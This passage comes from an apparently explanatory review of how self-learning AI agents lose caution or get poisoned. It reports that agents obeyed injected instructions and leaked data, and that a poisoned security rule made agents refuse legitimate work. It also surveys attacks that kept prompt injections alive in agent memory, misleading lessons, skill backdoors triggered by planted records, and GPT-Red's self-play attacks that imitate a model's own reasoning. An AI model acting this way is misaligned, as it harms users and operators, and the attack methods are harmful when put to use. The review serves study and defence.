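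Shao and colleagues report that leading models acted badly in more than 60% of cases, but the models differed widely. In one of the three runs, the AI judge found 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 responses unsafe, 23 of Claude Sonnet 4's and 14 of GPT-5's. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, though, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary work would produce them.

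Researchers came closer to answering that with a simulated customer-service agent. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played customers with complaints or questions about policy. Another played the service agent, which chose between actions such as explaining, exchanging and refunding. The agent could see how often each action had succeeded before, along with examples. An evaluator rated each reply, and the rating went into the agent's memory. This continued for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave the agent ten test requests.

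The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked. One event could plausibly matter this much because a new memory can appear in the prompt for every similar request from then on, whereas a single step of training on weights usually changes a model only slightly.

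However, this was one run with ten test requests at a time, which is too little to show that memory usually fails suddenly. The ratings are also in some doubt, because the evaluator's instructions printed in the paper come from a sales scenario and allow high marks only for a salesperson who lies about a drone. If the refund experiment used similar instructions, its ratings favoured misconduct from the start.

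Shao and colleagues also found that agents with memory invented a result slightly more often when a tool was broken. Each of the two models they tested did so in three more cases out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Tools and workflows

To test how agents make and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and save a small program to do it. The second was similar but risky. For example, the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. (The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but in its table 76% is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) In about half of the unsafe cases the saved program was vulnerable, and in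 the rest the agent used a sound program carelessly.

Nobody measured how often the agents would have written insecure code for the second task without having done the first, so these numbers don't show that the agents became less careful. One of the researchers' extra examples better illustrates how reuse can add risk. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, which was adequate for that job. The agent later used the same tool on medical records, and it left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify someone.

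The workflow experiment included a proper comparison. AFlow, a program that searches for the best arrangement of steps for a language model to follow, started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. It then tried variations for 20 rounds, scoring them on ordinary coding problems. In the winning arrangement, the model wrote three answers independently and then chose among them. With this arrangement, the refusal rate on the malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

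The new workflow could remove most refusals, even though nothing in it looks dangerous. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the final step always selects an answer containing code over a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals, which has a probability of $0.363^3$, or about 4.8%. In the examples they examined, Shao and colleagues found that the final step did favour more detailed answers. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

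The arithmetic gives a lower limit on how often the model refuses three times in a row. The actual rate should be higher, because a model tends to refuse some requests every time and others never. The measured 5.6% is very close to the limit, so either the refusals were surprisingly random, or something else in the new workflow, such as the wording of its prompts, also made the model less likely to refuse.

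Wording can greatly affect refusal rates. In a separate comparison, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a memory instead of a new workflow, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. The starting rate should have been close to the 36.3% in the workflow experiment, because the requests were the same and the same model had not yet learned anything. The ten-point difference between the starting rates presumably came from the setup alone.

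### When every stored task is harmless

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Absolute Zero, tested memory more carefully in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, and the weights never changed.

In the first set of experiments, each agent collected experience and then stopped. This experience came from 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, such as shops and forums, for browsing, and from 269 simulated chores for household work. A system called Agent Workflow Memory turned the records into short reusable procedures, and the agent received three items from memory for each new request. The table gives attack success rates, as percentages, before and after the agent gained this experience. The first two tests involve browsing and other web tasks, and the third involves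 dangerous household instructions.

| Model | BrowserART (100 requests) | Agent-SafetyBench (657) | SafeAgentBench (269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
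| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, by an average of 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. With 100 requests, a 12-point rise for a single model could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a rise in all 21 comparisons, although they are not fully independent because the models faced the same requests.

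In the second set, the agents kept learning as they worked, using ReasoningBank, a system that records general lessons from successes and failures. The attack success rate rose early and then mostly levelled off above its starting level. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues followed one agent for more than 800 tasks and described a continuing decline in safety, but the rate rose only from about 52% to a little over 55%, which is too small a change to conclude much about the long run.

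The researchers also checked whether the longer prompt caused the increase. They replaced the memories with wordier versions of the instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. Averaged over five models, attack success on BrowserART was 41.2% before learning, 53.4% with memories and 42.6% with padding. In the household test, the figures were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. Length explains almost none of the increase. This also makes Shao and colleagues' result for SE-Agent more believable, although the instruction in their prompt may still have had an effect.

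Agents were also less safe when they received more memories at a time, both on the web and in the household, even though every memory was harmless. In the household test, agents with seven or nine memories did consistently worse than agents with one or three.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of caution to memories that teach the agent to act but not to decline. Harmless tasks never call for a refusal, so memories built from them contain no examples of one, and the agent keeps reading about how to get things done. In one test, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cupboard. It cited a stored lesson about the importance of "activating key components" as a reason to light the candle first. When asked to open a cabinet and break a window, the agent applied a lesson about carrying out steps in order.

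In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a paper by some of the same researchers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found that agents rely on raw records of past work but often ignore or misread condensed lessons. The memories in the safety experiments were condensed, so it is odd that they changed agents' behaviour this much. Perhaps the specific advice matters less than the general impression that the request is one more job to finish. Giving agents lessons from unrelated tasks would test this. The length experiment could not, because its padding contained no experience of any kind.

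### Less careful or more capable

Some of the rise in attack success may reflect greater skill rather than less caution, because learning made the agents more capable. SE-Agent went from solving 46% of its software problems to solving 60%. AFlow's accuracy on coding problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, and SEAgent's success rate with one code editor rose from 13% to 40.5%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had three annotators review cases in which an agent had behaved safely without memories and unsafely with them. In some cases, the memories had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that a plan that had previously failed could now run. This explained at most 17% of any model's cases on BrowserART, but between 18% and 39% in the household test. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, looked the safest in the household test, probably because it often failed to produce a workable plan. Claude Sonnet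 4.5, which was easily the safest on BrowserART, looked the least safe in the household test.

The same analysis indicates how noisy the results are. The percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowserART fit 11 cases that turned unsafe, but its attack success in that experiment rose by only five requests out of 100. About six other requests must therefore have changed from unsafe to safe.

Refusal rates are better evidence of lost caution, because lack of skill doesn't make an agent refuse. The fall in SE-Agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% therefore can't be a side effect of better coding. The fall in AFlow's rate is more ambiguous, because the model may have refused as often as before while the final step discarded its refusals.

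AI judges scored nearly all of these results, but judging errors are probably not the main problem. For the 40 cases with misleading memories, human experts disagreed with the judge on at most two responses per model. For the tool tests, agreement was good but not perfect. If a judge is wrong equally often before and after learning, its errors would mostly make a real change look smaller rather than create a false one.

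A more basic limitation is that neither group compared self-taught agents with agents taught by people. Human-written solutions to the same harmless tasks would also contain no refusals, and they might have the same effect.

### Newer agents

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests with purely harmless experience on the leading models of late 2026. When Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers in October 2026, their citation for this effect was still the study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues.

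The closest thing to a follow-up is *Practice Makes Unsafe* by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They tested four current agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with several methods for turning past work into saved procedures, called skills. Each agent went through 25 sequences of tasks, which alternated between malicious tasks and related harmless ones. Each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a fresh session that kept only the saved skills.

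For instance, a user might ask an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. If someone else later asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project, the agent sets up the leak again. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the second request safely.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of program and method, comparing each with the same program given the same tasks without learning. Learning raised the success rate of malicious tasks in 17 combinations. All 21 produced unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over to the fresh session. Learning also made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who tracked only usefulness would often have seen only an improvement.

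This confirms that current agent programs can pick up unsafe habits. Unlike in the earlier experiments, however, the agents' experience included malicious tasks, so they had harmful successes to learn from. All four programs also ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. A different model might have refused more of the malicious tasks, leaving the agents fewer harmful successes to save.

Two other studies have the same limitation. They show that feedback can wear down good behaviour, but not that harmless work will. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded substantially less often when the researchers removed an agent's accumulated memory, but they had built that memory to include misleading material. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that well-behaved models stopped following their constraints as they kept learning, in settings where breaking the rules was repeatedly rewarded.

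### How much caution the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of the problems they found. After Absolute Zero, they trained the model on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. For memory, they added a note to the prompt saying that past experience was for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid harmful answers to the step that picks the final one. The last column below shows the share of the loss that each remedy recovered.

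| What had changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, Absolute Zero 7B | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory, SE-Agent | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory, SE-Agent | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memory, 40 written cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
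| Workflow, AFlow | Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow, AFlow | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

The extra training looks the most effective, but it had to repair a loss of only 18 requests out of 400. It also relied on a data set of safe and unsafe answers from outside the loop, which Shao and colleagues count as a return to human supervision. The changes to prompts were easy to make but left most of the damage in place. The workflow fix also requires someone to find the dangerous step before adding a warning to it, and the workflow search may produce a different workflow next time.

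One warning did have a large effect. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in public software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the time. Adding an instruction to refuse any project it found unsafe raised that rate to 69.0%. However, the low initial rate was a failure to check outside code, not a result of learning.

Mao and colleagues got better results by checking the skills themselves. In their system, SafeEvolve, one component reads each new skill and marks any unsafe passages, and another deletes or narrows those passages without adding anything. The system ranks candidate skills by usefulness minus risk when the agent searches for one, and retires skills that have led to harm. With OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also made the agent somewhat less useful in that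 session, because the agent needed some of the deleted passages. A second version tries each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. This version kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent and reduced harm to 5.3%.

If the problem is that memories contain no refusals, another remedy is to add some. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what went into memory. When they stored only cases in which the agent had carried out the harmful task, attack success kept rising. When they stored only refusals, most of the rise disappeared, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started to refuse some of them. In the household tests, storing both kinds of record gave intermediate results. The pattern was similar across four models.

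So the agents seem to have learned a general tendency to act or to refuse, rather than a better sense of which requests are harmful. Testing a remedy only on harmful requests is therefore risky, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Shao and colleagues found that their warning about memory left SE-Agent's success rate on software problems unchanged at 60%, but they did not report whether the warning about malicious code also made agents reject clean projects.

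It is also unclear how long these repairs would last. Shao and colleagues tested them on agents that had finished learning, whereas a deployed agent would keep collecting successes. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

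## Attacks that corrupt what a system learns

Harmless experience alone can make an agent less cautious, but an attacker can do more damage by choosing what the agent experiences. The effects of an attack on a fixed model usually end with the conversation, but a self-learning system may retain them in its memory, skills or weights. The system can then misbehave days later while working for someone who has had no contact with the attacker.

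### What happened to Tay

The best-known early case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated the way young Americans talk on Twitter. Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016 and apologised for it two days later, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay soon denied the Holocaust, and BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours.

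It is less certain than usually claimed that Tay learned to write offensive posts from its users. Some posts appeared because people asked Tay to repeat their words, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) explains, and a program can do that without learning anything. Tay composed other posts itself. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay progressing from repeating offensive posts to generating them, but a chatbot can also write offensive text because of what it learned before its release.

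The clearest claim of poisoning comes from a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the case study, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, the repeated phrases skewed Tay's data set, and Tay later used such language unprompted with innocent users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not identify the vulnerability.

### Web pages that stay in memory

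Many of today's agents keep their notes as text, so researchers can follow an attack from start to finish. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only publish a web page. In one scenario, a support agent looks up a technical problem, reads a page with hidden instructions, and saves part of it as a procedure that worked. Days later, the agent retrieves the procedure while helping a different customer and sends details of that customer's case to the attacker.

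The researchers tested agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. A sliding window keeps only the most recent text. A retrieval database keeps everything and looks up the entries most similar to the current request. Each agent first did tasks that led it to the malicious page, then did 20 unrelated tasks.

With the sliding window, ordinary hidden instructions disappeared once newer text pushed them out. The researchers' version survived every round because it kept sending the agent back to the page, where the agent picked up a fresh copy. In the database, about 240 copies of their version accumulated, compared with about 100 copies of ordinary instructions. When the agent looked up 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

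The database experiment, though, used 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the page, so it can't show what one accidental visit would do. The attack's persistence in the sliding window also depended on the page staying available, so blocking the page would probably have ended the attack.

The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word, but about 12% of the time when it stored a written reflection on each session, because the reflection often left the instruction out. Warnings in the prompt about outside content helped much less, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

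### How memory systems compare

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced where such an instruction survives and where it gets lost. They built 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In each sequence, the attacker's only action was to add one malicious instruction to something the agent read during the first task. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five open-source memory systems.

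The table gives percentages for a plainly worded instruction, then for one that another language model revised to work better against that memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed | Runs in which it obeyed at least once later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98 | 90 → 93 | 21 → 44 | 46 → 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100 | 33 → 31 | 8 → 9 | 25 → 30 |
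| Letta | 99 → 96 | 65 → 72 | 15 → 46 | 17 → 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 → 77 | 57 → 72 | 8 → 21 | 15 → 40 |
| Memora | 98 → 99 | 86 → 93 | 20 → 30 | 39 → 67 |

Nearly all the systems stored the instruction, so retrieval explains more of the difference between them than storage does. With the plain wording, the agent obeyed on about 23% of the tasks for which it retrieved the instruction. The rate was almost the same for every system except Mem0 (14%). Graphiti did well because it returns short facts about how things are related. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the full instruction, but the facts it returned did not include it.

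An agent without memory could obey only during the first task, so the last column directly measures how much memory helps the attacker. With A-MEM and the plain wording, the agent obeyed immediately in 25% of runs and at least once later in 46%. With Graphiti and the revised wording, it obeyed immediately in 4% of runs and later in 30%. A security test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of those failures.

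The instruction also spread, because when an agent obeys it, the record of what the agent did goes into memory too and may later look like an established practice. With A-MEM, a copy from a later session appeared in 40% of the retrievals that contained the plain instruction and 63% of those that contained the revised wording. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies.

The effect usually faded with time and with competition from other memories. In sequences of up to 60 tasks that mixed all four kinds of work, the agent obeyed less often as time passed after the attack, except with Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in the prompt. When the memory was filled with about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack, the agent obeyed on at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. An agent with a nearly empty memory therefore seems to be the easiest to poison. But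 even with the full memory, the agent using Memora obeyed at least once in 45% of runs.

### Lessons that mislead

A filter could in principle recognise a planted instruction as malicious. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid detection by giving agents examples that were correct in themselves but taught a bad lesson. The attacker posed as an ordinary user and submitted ten cases. Each described an unusual problem, a method that suited it, and a disaster that another method would cause. The agent then reflected on the cases and wrote general rules for itself.

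For example, after reading about trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard, one agent decided to check the weather before every booking, including a flight to an indoor business meeting. That rule only wastes a step, but similar rules in mathematics and medicine produced wrong answers. An agent running on GPT-4o solved 83% of 350 school mathematics problems with no memory and 91% after learning from ordinary experience, but only 40% after learning from the attacker's cases. On medical questions, the figures were 84%, 87% and 43%. In both subjects, the poisoned agent did much worse than the agent with no memory. The attack still worked after 50 further harmless queries.

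The attack worked best when everything the agent reflected on came from the attacker, and it had little effect when most of the cases were ordinary ones. Without the threatened disasters, the attack success rate in mathematics was 15% instead of 59%. The cases were meant to be correct, but one of the medical examples printed in the paper gives Crohn's disease as its solution when the symptoms point to ulcerative colitis. A careful check of the facts might have caught it.

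Summarising made this attack stronger, although it had weakened the one in *Zombie Agents*. Agents that turned the cases into general rules failed more often than agents that kept the cases unchanged (59% against 47% in mathematics). The opposite effects make sense because a summary tends to drop an instruction unrelated to the task, but it can also stretch a special case into a rule. A developer who switches from full records to summaries may therefore reduce the risk from one attack while increasing the risk from the other.

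An AI auditor that looked for harmful or false content reduced the success rates of four other attacks on memory to below 15%, but reduced this attack's rate only to 40%. Having several agents debate each lesson before saving it worked better, lowering the rate to 29%.

### Skills distilled from task records

Some systems collect records of completed tasks and have a separate program turn them into a skill for later tasks. Although users can't edit the skill, which ought to make it safer than one downloaded from a public marketplace, they do influence the records it is made from.

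Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, used this route to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. Their attacker only submitted tasks, some of which led the agent to take an extra action whenever the trigger was present and to state the rule it was following. The program that wrote the skill then treated that rule as part of the task.

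Each skill came from 40 task records, half of which contained the trigger. On new tasks containing the trigger, agents completed the job and also performed the extra action 46% of the time with one skill-writing system and 51% with another. Skills made from clean records never caused the action. When the researchers wrote the rule directly into a skill, the rate was 52%, so submitting tasks was almost as effective as being able to edit the skill.

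These percentages understate the backdoor's reliability because they count only tasks that the agent also solved correctly. The agents solved 50% and 52% of the tasks with the trigger, so the hidden rule worked in more than nine out of ten of those. With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the rate was about 70% in both systems. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger was 3 to 5 points lower than with a clean skill, which an operator could easily overlook.

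In one of the systems, planting the trigger in five of 40 records gave the attack a 39% success rate. Up to five further updates from clean tasks did not remove the backdoor, and its success rate stayed between 42% and 47%. The extra actions were harmless stand-ins, such as adding a code to an answer. The experiment did not test whether a model would refuse to follow a rule that redirected payments.

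### A defence that learns to refuse too much

An agent's defenses can also learn from experience. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews what an agent has done and writes a new security rule if an AI judge finds that the agent caused harm. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses this process against the people it is protecting.

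Researchers hid an instruction in material that a workplace chat agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified the harm. But the rule SED wrote was often too broad, and restricted adding people even when an authorised user had asked for it.

Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 attempts at legitimate invitation and membership tasks. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%). In a second batch of runs it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks in all ten repetitions of both batches. The comparison agent had also learned rules, from an ordinary attack, so learning rules was not in itself the cause. The poisoned agent still did unrelated tasks perfectly and blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original kind of attack, so an operator who measured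 only security would have seen no problem.

With normal use, success on the legitimate tasks recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. Noor and Jiang also found that the same sort of rule could form without an attacker, because SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. They did not measure how often this happened.

The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored the instructions, so SED had no harm to learn from. Attempts to corrupt SED more directly also failed. For instance, its judge rejected all ten fake reports of harm.

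Two remedies raised success on legitimate tasks without weakening the protection against the original attack. Showing SED a similar but legitimate request when it wrote the rule raised success from 52% to 82%. Testing new rules on automatically generated legitimate requests, and narrowing any that blocked them, raised it to 88%. On another model, gpt-oss-120b, the first remedy worked better, raising success from 44% to 72%, while the second raised it to 60%.

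### Poison in the weights

Changes to a model's weights are harder to inspect than changes to its memory, skills or security rules, which are text that someone could read and delete. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies companies that show users several outputs, such as images, and train the next model on the ones users pick. A competitor could pay people to pick images that most users dislike.

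Let $h$ be the weight that honest users give an image, so that they pick one with $h=3$ three times as often as one with $h=1$. Let $m$ be the weight that malicious users give it, and $\phi$ the share of users who are malicious. If people choose from a large number of images, Wei and Zhang's equation for the next model implies that the average of $h$ changes in one round by

$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{\operatorname{E}[h]}+\phi\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,m)}{\operatorname{E}[m]}$$

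The first term comes from honest users' choices and is never negative. The second comes from malicious users' choices and contains a covariance that is negative when those users favour what honest users dislike. If malicious users' tastes are positively related to everyone else's, the model keeps improving despite them.

Suppose there are only good and bad images, honest users prefer the good ones three to one, and malicious users prefer the bad ones three to one. If 20% of users are malicious, the model still ends up making only good images. If 30% are malicious, it settles at 90% good images, and if 40% are, it settles at 70%. In this example, a small group of attackers has no lasting effect, but a larger group can do permanent damage without being a majority.

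Real data helps to prevent collapse but is a weaker defence here. Wei and Zhang found that mixing it in does not guarantee that the model stays aligned with honest users, because the malicious choices continue in every round. Attackers in this loop act through human feedback, so adding more of it would help only if the additional people were honest.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They built on the experiments in which one model passed a love of owls to another through lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists for a user named Michael, none of which contained any German. A copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered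 Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. The likely explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either one. It mostly links German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the name is

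$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration ($a=50$, $c=1{,}500$), the formula gives 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean lists. They did not derive these values from independent measurements, so the close match is not much of a test.

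The effect also appeared with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. With that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced most of the cheating examples with the model's own normal answers, the figure rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate hardly changed, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

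The attack works only if the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack and there are enough of them (about 500 in the German experiment). The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the ordinary number lists as the clean data, the attack produced no German. The language models were small, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the researchers did not test pretraining.

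The result could matter for self-training because the clean examples were mostly the original model's own output, and a system that trains on its own work would produce large amounts of such data without anyone intending it. Nobody has tested this over repeated rounds of self-training, but the result is a reason not to approve a suspicious batch of data just because it has no effect when tested alone.

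### How this differs from poisoning a human-curated data set

Models that learn from human-curated data are vulnerable too. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data. Self-learning changes who admits the data, how quickly it takes effect, and how easily someone can withdraw it.

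A company that assembles a training set can choose its sources and inspect the data before training. In the agent experiments, software decided what to keep, and the attacker only had to be a user or publish a web page. Saving text can also give it more authority than it had before. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store text from permission to let it guide later actions. An agent might reasonably save a web page for reference without treating it as an instruction. But in MemoryDojo, the retrieved notes went straight into the prompt with the user's request.

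Poisoned data in a conventional training set has no effect until the company trains and releases a model, which gives people time to find it. But SED wrote its overly broad rule after one episode, and the skill-writing systems needed only one batch of 40 tasks. Someone reviewing the memory once a month would be too late to prevent the first harm.

The one advantage a learning agent can have is that bad material is easier to remove. Its operator can delete a bad note in seconds, while removing the influence of a few documents from a model's weights may require retraining the model. But the operator has to find the note, along with any copies, summaries and skills that came from it. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path proves an attack works, while proving recovery requires checking every place from which the influence could return.

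## Self-training that makes a model harder to attack

Most of the training loops described so far, including Absolute Zero, rewarded a model for solving tasks, pleasing users or agreeing with itself, but not for resisting attacks. Loops that do reward resistance can make a model much harder to attack.

### Image classifiers that labelled their own data

Most of this work uses *adversarial training*, in which a model trains on attacks against it. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers from the tiny pixel changes that can fool them. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the program looks for the small change $\delta$ that causes the largest error $\ell$. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed image:

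$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change.

Adversarial training needs many more images than ordinary training, and labels cost money. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on a standard set of labelled pictures, used it to label 500,000 more from the web, and then ran adversarial training on both sets. Accuracy under attack was more than 5 percentage points above the previous best. On photographs of house numbers, the gain from the classifier's labels came within one point of the gain from true labels.

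Self-labelling did almost no harm here compared with human labels. One likely reason is that adversarial training mainly teaches a classifier to give nearly identical images the same label, which it can learn even from images with wrong labels. The robustness came from training on attacks, and the self-made labels only provided more data for that training.

Later researchers made further progress using images from generative models, but in 2024 the best classifiers on the same standard set were still right only about 74% of the time under attack.

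### How GPT-Red trains attackers and defenders together

The hidden instructions that poisoned agents' memories are examples of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants commands in text that an agent will read. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections and presented in July 2026. The name comes from "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

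Training starts with an attacking model and several defending models, all of which can already reason well. In each round, the program picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of documents. It also picks a place where an outsider could have written something, such as a search result or the body of an email. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. It writes text to put in that place, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result.

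When the attacker submits a final version, software and other language models check that it has changed only what a real outsider could change. An attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. Otherwise, the program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue with its task. The attacker gets a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender gets one only if it ignores the attack and finishes the original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

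Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning. In one example, a malicious search result contained what looked like the defender's own notes about a company policy, ending with a decision to run a command. The defender mistook the notes for its own and ran the command, which sent out simulated user data.

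Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker needed to learn by training defenders against three kinds of opponent. The first was a fixed language model instructed to attack, the second was a fixed model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and the third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The fixed attackers were automated too, so the difference came from the attacker's learning. However, most of the test attacks came from attackers that OpenAI had trained in similar ways, which may have favoured the self-play defenders.

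In early experiments, a single defender was not enough because the attacker often settled on a narrow group of tricks, which gave the defender little training against other attacks. With several defenders, each robust to different attacks, no single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each defender's weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that had worked on one often failed on the others.

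The training also showed little sign of the rock-paper-scissors cycles that can disrupt self-play. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender.

People supplied the tasks, the malicious goals, the rules about what an attacker may change, and the checks used to decide who had won, though they did not write GPT-Red's attacks. The full-scale run started from GPT-5.5, which had already been trained extensively, and used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

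### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held out the stronger half. They also held out some tasks from each area and all of agentic coding. During training, the share of the held-out attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50%, and as high as 89%. This is a large gain, although many attacks still succeeded.

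The researchers also tested models in scenarios from a public contest in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red could revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% of them succeeded against GPT-5.6, a lower rate than against any of the earlier models tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the contest's original human attacks. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

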